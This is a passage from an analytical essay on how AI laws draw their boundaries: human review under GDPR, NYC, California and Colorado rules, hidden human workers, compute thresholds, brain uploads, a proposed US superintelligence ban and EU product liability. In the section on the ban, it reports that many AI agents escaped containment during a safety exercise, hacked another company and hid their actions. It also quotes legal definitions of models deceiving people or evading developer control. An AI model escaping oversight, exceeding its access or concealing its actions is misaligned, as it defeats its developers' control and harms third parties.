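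Laws that only forbid harms, such as discrimination statutes, are the easiest to apply to unusual technology. An employer who rejects women because of their sex breaks the law whether a manager, a regression or a dish of neurons made the ranking. But these laws can be enforced only after somebody discovers the harm. An applicant who never learns that a machine ranked her has little reason to suspect discrimination, and a law that requires employers to tell her must specify which technologies or uses it covers. Laws that act only after the harm are also poorly suited to disasters, because compensation comes too late for the people who most needed protection.

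For decisions about people, Colorado's method looks better than a definition of AI. It applies to the nerve cells and the upload for a reason that concerns the applicants, and it doesn't reward a company for choosing an older technique. But it can't replace a definition of AI everywhere, because some duties are about AI itself. Colorado's legislators created one such duty in the same session. On 29 May, fifteen days after signing the ADMT act, Polis signed a chatbot law that, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026), requires companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and not a human. The chatbot law put the term "artificial intelligence" back into the same part of the state's consumer-protection statute.

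## People who check, steer or secretly do the work

Colorado's chatbot law is aimed at machines that users might mistake for people. Some companies have instead sold the work of hidden employees as AI. Other services openly combine people and machines. For example, a recruiter approves a program's ranking of job applicants, or an operator remotely steers a robot through someone's kitchen. Most legal definitions of AI would cover a system unless people did nearly all the work. Several laws on automated decisions stop applying with much less human involvement, and a company can sometimes avoid them by having an employee look at the result.

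### Approval comes after the output

The European Commission considers a system to lack autonomy only if it is designed to be operated entirely by hand. An expert system that produces its own recommendation therefore has enough autonomy, even if a person then decides whether to follow it. Autonomy depends on how the output is produced, so a program that ranks job applicants is just as autonomous if a recruiter rejects its ranking.

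The OECD's definition allows even more human involvement. The OECD says that humans and machines can both provide a system's input, and its 2024 memorandum says that humans can also be the system's sensors and actuators. A warehouse worker who tells a program which shelves are empty, and then carries boxes where it directs, would be both a sensor and an actuator. The program is still an AI system if it works out where the boxes should go.

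In the United States, one part of the 2018 defense definition of AI covers systems that work "without significant human oversight". A company that supervises its product closely could argue that this part doesn't apply, though other parts might still cover the product. Congress left the phrase out of the 2020 definition, as Nathan Walker notes in the handbook entries by Custis, Walker and colleagues.

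Human involvement does matter later in applying the EU AI Act, when a company works out whether its system is high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they do not materially influence decisions, for example because they only do preparatory work for a person's assessment. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means evaluating their personal characteristics by automated means. A program that ranks applicants does this, so it stays high-risk even if a manager carefully checks the ranking.

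### The score that was already a decision

Data-protection law regulates the decision rather than the system. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A company can still automate such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the result.

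The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by paying a clerk to press the last button. The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor assessment of her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

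The German court that referred the case saw that she could get no explanation if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. People may have taken part in the lending decisions, but a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, so the article protects people even if they never object.

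After SCHUFA, a human's involvement does little to show that a decision wasn't automated. A court has to find out what usually happens after a low score, and the company that sells the score may be the one making the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar result in a 2023 employment case, finding that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in dismissing several drivers.

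A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the recruiter relied on the program, though, because a good recruiter and a good program would often choose the same people independently. To show reliance, a claimant would need cases in which the program was wrong and the recruiter followed it anyway.

Article 22 may still change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would no longer frame the rule as a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among the member states dropped that change. The member states agreed on their position on the wider reform on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

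### Forty percent, thirty-five and twenty-five

New York City tried to define human involvement more exactly. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers hiring and promotion tools that come from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, if an employer uses them "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under rules the city adopted in 2023, a computer must at least partly identify the inputs and their relative importance. This condition includes logistic regression but excludes a checklist written by a manager.

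Under the same rules, substantially assisting or replacing a decision means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors.

Suppose a hotel chain bases 40% of an applicant's mark on work history, 35% on a skills test and 25% on a program's score of the CV. It interviews everyone with at least 70 points out of 100. One applicant gets 80 for work history, 80 on the test and 30 from the program:

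0.40 × 80 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.25 × 30 = 67.5

She gets no interview. If the program had given her 40, she would have reached exactly 70 and got one. The program changed the outcome, but the law doesn't cover the program under the 2023 rules because two other criteria have more weight.

Official weights can also hide how much a program matters. If nearly all the applicants get between 75 and 85 for work history and on the test, those two criteria together can separate them by at most 7.5 points. If the program's scores run from 20 to 90, it can separate them by up to 17.5. The program then affects the ranking most, even though it has the smallest weight. A better test would compare the results with and without the program, though that takes more work than reading the weights.

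### Review as an exemption, review as a right

California and Colorado both describe what a proper human reviewer does, but for opposite purposes. California's regulations, which the state's privacy agency finalized in 2025, apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must give notice before it uses the technology and explain it on request. In many cases it must also let people opt out or appeal to a human.

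In Colorado, having a careful reviewer does not exempt the technology from the law. The Colorado General Assembly's test is whether the output "materially influences" a decision. Output meets this test if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people or by narrowing the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

In Colorado, "meaningful human review" happens after the decision, if a rejected applicant asks for it. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to override the decision, look at the primary evidence and have enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. The act also requires a reviewer who "does not default to the system output". A company has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could become a large exception for employers that reject thousands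 of people a week.

California's approach lets a business avoid paperwork by employing competent reviewers, which gives it a reason to hire them when it might otherwise save the wages. Applicants may then get a fair review before the decision instead of an appeal after it. But the exemption also rewards a business that only claims to have competent reviewers, and an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to challenge the claim. Colorado's approach avoids this problem because an employer gains less by exaggerating what its staff do.

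### One vacancy in four places

Suppose the hotel chain uses its program to fill the same kind of job in Dublin, New York, Los Angeles and Denver, with 200 applicants in each city and 20 interviews to offer. The table gives the likely result for four ways of using the program, assuming the chain is large enough for California's rules.

| How the chain uses the program | GDPR Article 22 (Dublin) | New York City | California | Colorado |
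|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program rejects 180 people and nobody looks | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter approves the whole list in ten minutes | Probably covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter studies every file and the program's score counts for 40%, more than anything else | Unclear | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A recruiter studies every file and the score counts for 25%, less than anything else | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |

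Ten minutes for 200 applicants is three seconds each, which is too short to analyze an application. In Dublin, the chain's records would probably show that applicants with low scores were nearly always rejected. In New York, the recruiter is relying on the program's output alone, even if a policy document mentions other factors.

New York and California treat the third arrangement differently. New York's test depends on how much weight the score gets, regardless of the quality of the recruiter's work. California exempts the chain because its recruiter considers other information and can disagree with the score. Under Article 22, the chain's heavy use of the score suggests that its decision draws strongly on the score, but if the recruiter often departed from the ranking, that would be good evidence that the decision was not solely automated.

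In the fourth arrangement, only Colorado is likely to protect the applicant who missed an interview by 2.5 points. There, she would learn that a program had scored her and could ask a person to look again. In the other three places she might never hear about the program, although the EU's rules for high-risk AI should give her some protection in Dublin from December 2027.

None of these differences depends on how the program works. If the chain used neurons on a chip in all four cities, the table would hardly change. The possible exception is New York, where the 2023 rules refer to "mathematical, computer-based techniques" and a maker of biocomputers might dispute that this covers its product.

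### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

New York's law took effect in July 2023, so there is some evidence of how employers respond to a threshold like this. A covered employer must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. In the city's example, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men, or 48%, and 555 of 1,181 women, or 47%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an *impact ratio* of about 0.98.

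US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. In the city's example, one group, Native American women, falls below that line. The tool selects 7 of 17, which gives a ratio of 0.789 against white men, the most selected group. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to about 0.90, so an auditor can't conclude much from so small a group. The law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

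*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, or about 5% and 3%. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting a missing report. The employer may have no such tool, not know about the law, have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Outsiders can't tell which, because the employer decides for itself how much weight its staff give the output. Two employers could use the same product and only one would have to audit it.

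The low numbers therefore do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law, but they are hard to explain if all the employers complied. In a 2022 survey by the human-resources association SHRM, 64% of companies used AI or other automation to review or screen résumés, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). At that rate, about 250 of the 391 employers would have had some kind of tool, though not all of these tools would meet the city's definition.

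Some employers gave an invalid reason for claiming that the law didn't cover their tools. Ben Fichter, whose company had audited tools for a few dozen vendors, said many told him their tool "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making." Even if that were true, it wouldn't be enough, because the law also covers tools that substantially assist a decision.

Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but *Null Compliance* suggests that employers' discretion could also explain the pattern. An employer with a worse result had good reason not to publish it, because the maximum fine for a year of daily violations is $547,500 and a discrimination case could cost much more.

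The city did little to test what employers claimed. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective". The responsible agency reviewed the published material of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. When the auditors made test calls to the city's complaint line, 75% never reached the agency.

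That may be changing. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Sam Levine became its commissioner in early 2026, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the areas where the firm expects tougher enforcement. More inspectors would catch employers who misdescribe what their recruiters do, but they could not do much about an employer that honestly gives its program a weight of 25%.

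### Reviewers who follow the machine

An exemption for human review makes sense only if the reviewers catch mistakes. They often miss them, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. Article 14 of the AI Act names this bias and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of it.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) describes a résumé-screening experiment in which 528 people chose among equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or when the recommendations favored no race. When the recommendations favored one race, participants favored it too, in up to 90% of cases.

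The 90% is probably close to an upper limit for this kind of task, because the candidates were equally qualified. Participants would presumably have resisted a program that recommended an unqualified surgeon. But biased hiring tools favor one plausible candidate over another and rarely make such obvious mistakes, and the participants seldom corrected that kind of bias.

Better software may even make the reviewers worse, because they have little reason to check a program closely when it is almost always right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters recommendations of differing quality. Those with the more accurate program judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one, apparently because they put in less effort.

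This is a serious weakness in any law that exempts a system because a qualified person reviews its output. The recruiter in California may have the training, the files and the authority, and still agree with nearly all of the program's output. Colorado's requirement that the reviewer not default to the output addresses the right problem, but an inspector can't tell from a single case whether the reviewer deferred. An employer could measure deference by slipping in test applications with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many the reviewer corrects. None of the four laws requires such a test.

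### A shopping app with no automation

Nate, an American startup, offered an app that it said could buy things from any online shop with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million, in part by telling investors that the app's AI could complete purchases without people except in unusual cases. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege that the AI completed effectively none of the purchases, and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines entered the orders by hand.

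If the allegations are true, Nate's checkout service probably wasn't an AI system under the EU or OECD definitions, because the contractors did the inferring. The Commission's exclusion for fully manual systems would also apply. Other parts of the product may have qualified, since prosecutors say Nate had acquired AI technology and hired data scientists. Even then, the AI Act imposes few duties for a shopping assistant.

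To prove fraud, prosecutors have to show that Saniger knowingly told investors something false that mattered to their decision. They can do that with the company's own automation figures, and they don't need to define artificial intelligence because contractors are clearly not software. Similarly, under consumer law, the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim that is likely to mislead customers about something important to them, and a customer may well care whether a stranger reads her address and card number.

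The law is less clear when software does some of the work. Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the company had misled investors by claiming the system eliminated human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders needed human help. Presto's product was still AI under the definitions, because a system that recognizes speech and proposes an order is an AI system even if an employee corrects most of its proposals.

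Hidden workers matter more when the service judges people. Suppose a vendor sells the hotel chain an "AI" ranking of applicants, but underpaid workers abroad read the CVs and type in the scores. Article 22 of the GDPR would not apply, because people made the judgments. New York's law would not either, because no computer chose the criteria. Colorado's might, if the vendor's software turned the workers' scores into a ranking. So applicants would mostly lose the notices, audits and explanations that come with an automated tool, although the workers may be just as biased and much more rushed. Discrimination law and the GDPR's general rules would still protect the applicants, and the hotel chain could sue the vendor for misdescribing its product.

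Companies also use hidden workers temporarily and train a model on their answers. The service becomes an AI system once the model starts to generate answers itself, even if it does so in only one case in a hundred. Customers would see no difference at that point, and the company might not notice that its legal position had changed.

AI laws such as the AI Act require companies to disclose when people are talking to an AI, but not when a person is presented as an AI. European privacy law partly fills this gap by requiring companies to say who receives personal data and whether it leaves the EU.

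### Robots and cars with a distant operator

In remote operation, a person does the work, as Nate's contractors did, but openly, as with a human check. In October 2025, the company 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid household robot priced at $20,000. It said that NEO would do some chores by itself and that owners could schedule sessions in which a 1X employee wearing a headset controlled the robot to do chores it had not learned. The employee would see the home through the robot's cameras, so 1X promised that owners could mark rooms as off limits and have people blurred.

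NEO is an AI system under the EU definition even while an employee operates it remotely. The Commission excludes systems designed to operate solely by hand, so a robot's status depends on its capabilities rather than its current use. Learned software may also be keeping the robot balanced while the employee moves its arms. The user of the brain-controlled robot arm at UCLA shared control with software in a similar way, but was in the room and was the person the arm served.

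A robot that a person controls at every moment, with no learned component, would fall outside the definition. The law on product safety, negligence and employment would still apply if it injured someone. The maker would have good reason to record the operator's movements and train a model on them. Once that model controlled the robot for even one chore, the robot would be an AI system.

Waymo's robotaxis sometimes send an employee a question about a confusing scene, such as whether a road is closed, but they keep driving and don't have to follow the answer. In 2023, the chief executive of Cruise, then a competitor, said its cars were getting remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban environments. Both companies' cars are AI systems because software determines how they steer and brake.

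In Las Vegas, employees of the German company Vay drive rental cars to customers remotely, from a control station with camera feeds, a steering wheel and pedals. The customer then gets in and drives normally. If nothing in the car infers anything, the AI Act would not cover an identical service in Europe. In practice, most new cars have emergency braking that recognizes pedestrians. That component is very likely an AI system, but a regulator learns nothing about the risks of the remote driver from knowing that the car has it.

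The main risk of remote driving is delay. At 50 kilometers an hour, a driver who sees the road a fifth of a second late brakes about 2.8 meters late. If the connection fails, nobody is driving. An accuracy test or a bias audit would reveal neither problem. Germany adopted separate rules for remote driving in 2025, which is more sensible than asking whether a remotely driven car counts as AI.

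## Laws that define advanced AI by computing power or ability

Some recent laws aim to prevent large-scale disasters, such as an AI helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A credit scorecard can do neither, so these laws add a second definition that covers only the most advanced AI. Most base it on the amount of computation used to train a model, but a bill that reached Congress in September 2026 bases it mainly on what a system can do.

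### What a threshold counts

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. Engineers estimate it for a typical language model with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the computer works out how to correct the model. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's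 main threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 that California and New York use.

Lawmakers are worried about what models can do, but there is no agreed test for dangerous ability, and a developer can't test a model before it exists. A company does know before training roughly how much computing it will use, because it has to reserve the chips. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 800 years to reach 10^25 operations, and 10,000 of them would need about a month. Small firms therefore don't reach the threshold. According to a California Legislature analysis, companies above 10^26 operations spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

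Compute is still only a proxy for ability. Better methods achieve the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models each year. Models can also perform better by computing for longer when they answer a question, and that computation is not part of training.

### Europe, California and New York

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI apply to a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggests a rough test, under which a model is general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only plays chess is not general-purpose, however much computing was used to train it.

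Providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk* have stricter duties. They must test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities, but its provider can argue that it is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results and the number of users.

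California's SB 53 uses a fixed compute threshold instead of a presumption. It covers a "frontier model", which Mayer Brown (2025) summarizes as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is "trained on a broad data set", designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. Most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators raised this figure from $100 million and dropped models below the compute threshold to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

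New York's RAISE Act now follows California. The original version required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it would regulate large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed amendments in March 2026. The amendments also base the category of "large frontier developer" on revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

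| Law | Training compute | What else the model must be | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | about 10^23, as a rough guide | general and able to do many distinct tasks | August 2025 |
| EU, systemic risk | more than 10^25, as a presumption | a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 | a foundation model | January 2026 |
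| New York RAISE Act, as amended | more than 10^26 | a foundation model | January 2027 |

### An upload's first year

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, estimated that emulating a human brain at the level of spiking neurons would take about 10^18 floating-point operations a second. Shiu's fly model works at this level of detail. A rough calculation gives the same figure. A brain has nearly 10^11 neurons with perhaps 10^4 synapses each, or about 10^15 synapses. If a computer updates each one a thousand times a second, with about one operation per update, it performs 10^18 operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds:

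10^18 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^25

The emulation would pass the EU's figure after 116 days and California's after a little over three years. These times depend on how much detail the emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that an emulation that also models the electrical behavior of each neuron's branches would need 10^22 operations a second, which would reach 10^25 in 17 minutes. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations a second is probably enough to match the brain's abilities without copying it. At that rate, reaching 10^25 would take more than 300 years.

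However, the laws count only computation used for training. The computation a chatbot uses to answer a customer doesn't count, and running a brain emulation seems much the same. If a company starts the emulated accountant and immediately puts her to work on tax returns, her training compute after a year is arguably zero.

The answer changes if the company first runs her for a year so that she can learn a new tax code. According to the AI Act's recitals, the EU's count includes activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before release, so that year of study would count and would take her past 10^25. California's count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so a longer period of study could matter there too. But an upload that can form memories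 also learns from every client, so the same computation both serves the client and changes the model. The laws provide no way to divide it between the two.

Building the upload might exceed the EU threshold by itself. Images of a whole human brain would take up at least 2 × 10^21 bytes. If the software that traces the neurons performs 10,000 operations per byte, a modest figure for an image-recognition network, the tracing takes 2 × 10^25 operations. Like training, this work sets the model's parameters before release. The company could again answer that the software is measuring a brain, which is different from learning. The tracing would take just as many operations if the person had never learned to read, which supports the company's argument.

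### A culture's year

Now take a culture of 800,000 neurons, about the number in a CL1. Assume that each neuron has 1,000 synapses and fires once a second on average, and that every firing sends a signal across all of its synapses. The number of these synaptic events in a year is:

800,000 × 1,000 × 1 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2.5 × 10^16

This is 400 million times below the EU's 10^25 and 4 billion times below 10^26. The assumptions are rough, but with ten times as many synapses and ten times as much firing, the culture would still be 4 million times below the EU figure.

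Read strictly, the laws can count only the operations of the CL1's ordinary processor, so the total for its cells is zero. The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as a mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, and neurons don't store such numbers. California also counts operations on integers (whole numbers), but that doesn't change the total.

A regulator could try to convert synaptic events into operations, but there is no agreed rate for doing so. A signal may fail to cross a synapse. If it does cross, its effect depends on where it reaches the receiving cell, and it may strengthen the connection for days. A simulation might use one operation to represent all this, or thousands, depending on how detailed it is. At 1,000 operations per event, the culture would still fall below the EU threshold by a factor of 400,000.

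The difference between the units is clearer for a whole brain. If each of its 86 billion neurons has 10,000 synapses and fires once a second, a living human brain has about 2.7 × 10^22 synaptic events a year. That is nearly 400 times below the EU threshold, whereas the emulation of the same brain was three times above it. The two would have the same abilities, but the emulation scores about a thousand times higher because the computer updates every synapse a thousand times a second whether or not a signal arrives.

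### Trained, broad and designed

Even if an upload's operations count toward the threshold, the rest of the definition may exclude it. In California, the accountant's company could argue that she was not "trained on a broad data set". Her forty years of school, work and family life were broad, but nobody assembled them as data, and the data the company did use came from a single brain. It could also argue that nobody designed her for "generality of output". The threshold also refers to the "computing power" used in training, and she did her learning before any computer was involved. The company would need to win only one of these arguments. New York adopted the same definition, so it has the same gap.

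*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading its developer's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, extortion or theft if a human did it. An upload could do any of these things, but the law would not require its maker to plan for them, because the maker would not have trained a frontier model.

The EU's wording is more flexible. Its definition of a general-purpose model mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, such as the next word. The word "including" introduces that phrase, so self-supervision is an example and not a condition. If an upload is an AI model at all, there is a good case that it is a general-purpose one, since people can do many distinct tasks. Its provider would then have to publish a summary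 of the content used for training, which for the accountant might mean either the images of her brain or her life history.

An emulated accountant would count as a systemic risk only if she had high-impact capabilities. Without the presumption based on computing power, the Commission would have to compare her with the best existing models, and an ordinary accountant would do badly against them in mathematics and programming. A team of emulated virologists might have high-impact capabilities.

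A biocomputer does not meet these definitions because its abilities are not general and its data is not broad. One cell culture, for example, learned to follow a smell on a small grid. If a company combined cell cultures with a large language model, the language model could bring the product under the law, regardless of the cells.

### Whether the gap costs anything

No upload exists and living cultures can do only very simple tasks, so it is fair to argue that these gaps do no harm today and that legislators should focus on trained networks, which are the systems with dangerous abilities now. This argument is convincing for biocomputers, because they are far below the thresholds by any method of counting, and frontier-model duties would burden laboratories without making anyone safer.

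The reply is weaker for brain emulations, because their abilities would not grow gradually. Developers of trained models usually move from weak versions to stronger ones, which gives lawmakers some warning. The first working emulation of a skilled chemist would have a chemist's abilities on its first day, and its developer could run as many copies as its computers could support. Legislation takes longer than that. For example, New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025 and takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

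Scanning a human brain would take years and cost a great deal, however, so lawmakers would probably get warning in another way. The European Commission could respond by designating a general-purpose model whose compute is below the threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but the legislature would still have to act on the advice. New York's financial regulator can write rules under the RAISE Act, but it would struggle to extend the word "trained" to a brain emulation that nobody had trained.

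The same weakness already matters for ordinary AI. If a developer finds a way to produce a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations, that model does not count as a frontier model under SB 53. A definition based on ability would cover both that model and the upload.

### A ban on superintelligence

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban two kinds of system, both defined by ability. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes one as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the other as a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Neither description depends on how the system is built or what it is made of.

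The bill also bans systems that have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). The bill lists six of these characteristics, and a system with any one of them is banned. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

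The bill also has a compute threshold, but only for a temporary measure. It would pause work on AI trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies building such AI would need a charter from the department.

An accurate upload of an accountant, running at normal speed, would match human performance but not beat it. She might have qualified under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill from before they introduced it, which required a system only to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Matching is not enough under the later wording, but the company could still trigger the ban by speeding her up. At 100 times normal speed, she would do a year's work in less than four days, and a court would have to decide whether that is better performance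 or only faster performance.

The ban would apply to her much sooner because of the precursor traits. She can lie, so she can deceive humans. An emulated chemist could help design a weapon, and an emulated programmer could speed up AI research. The bill would ban a machine for abilities that are lawful in a person, so if an upload counts as an AI system, almost any human upload would be illegal. The ban also covers possession, so a company that already had an upload might have to delete it, which could mean killing someone.

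Cultured nerve cells on a chip are nowhere near superintelligence, and they can't lie or write code. But they keep rewiring themselves, so on a literal reading they modify their own functions, as does a speech decoder that retrains itself. A sensible court would ask whether that trait "could lead to" superintelligence in the system before it, and would find that neither system is covered. That reasoning works only if "could lead to" limits the six listed traits. If the list is instead a set of traits that Congress has already judged dangerous, the court could not exclude either system on that ground.

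### The objection that it bans existing AI

Reason mainly objects that the traits describe AI already in use. It cites the sponsors' press release, which stated that today's models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. It adds that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. The penalties can reach 20 years in prison in some cases, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

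The sponsors concede much of this. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the medical breakthroughs that AI could bring. But the sponsors do want to stop the most advanced development, and they cite the abilities of current models as the reason. Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that, when announcing the bill, Sanders also cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they were doing. Those agents had at least two of the six traits.

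So the bill's coverage of existing frontier models is probably deliberate. But the phrase "deceive humans" is too broad, because it could also describe a small chatbot that bluffs in a card game. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. According to Reason, the September bill uses that term once and never defines it, so a narrower bill would need to define it.

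Ability is also hard to know in advance. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, but it may discover that a model can deceive people only after building it, when it may already have broken the law. A law could address this by using compute to choose which systems to test and the test results to decide what happens next. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Sen. Josh Hawley, takes roughly this approach. It would set up an evaluation program at the Department of Energy for systems that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to Congress Docket, the energy secretary could propose a different definition, subject to approval by Congress. The government could therefore cover an upload without a new statute, but only if someone proposed the change.

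## Who pays when a borderline system causes harm

Legislators write laws on advanced AI to prevent disasters, but most accidents will be smaller, and someone who is injured mainly wants to know whom to sue. The answer rarely depends on the definition of AI. The OECD deliberately left liability out of its definition, and courts were compensating people hurt by machines long before AI existed.

An injured person can usually seek compensation in two ways. In *negligence*, she has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. In *product liability*, she has to show that a defect in a product caused her injury, but she doesn't normally have to show that the maker was careless. This helps her when the maker took every known precaution and still can't explain what its device did.

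### Europe's new product liability law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law for products that companies first sell or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. A recent correction moved the date from 9 December to 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

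The Directive defines a product as any movable thing and expressly includes software, electricity and raw materials. Software counts whether or not it infers anything. One of the law's stated aims is to protect claimants equally "irrespective of the technology involved". A spreadsheet program, a neural network and a box of living nerve cells can all be products. A service on its own is not a product, but a digital service that a product needs in order to work can count as a component of it.

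Only human beings can claim compensation, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of private data. The law does not cover discrimination, so a job applicant rejected by a biased program has no claim under it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. A recital adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behavior causes harm.

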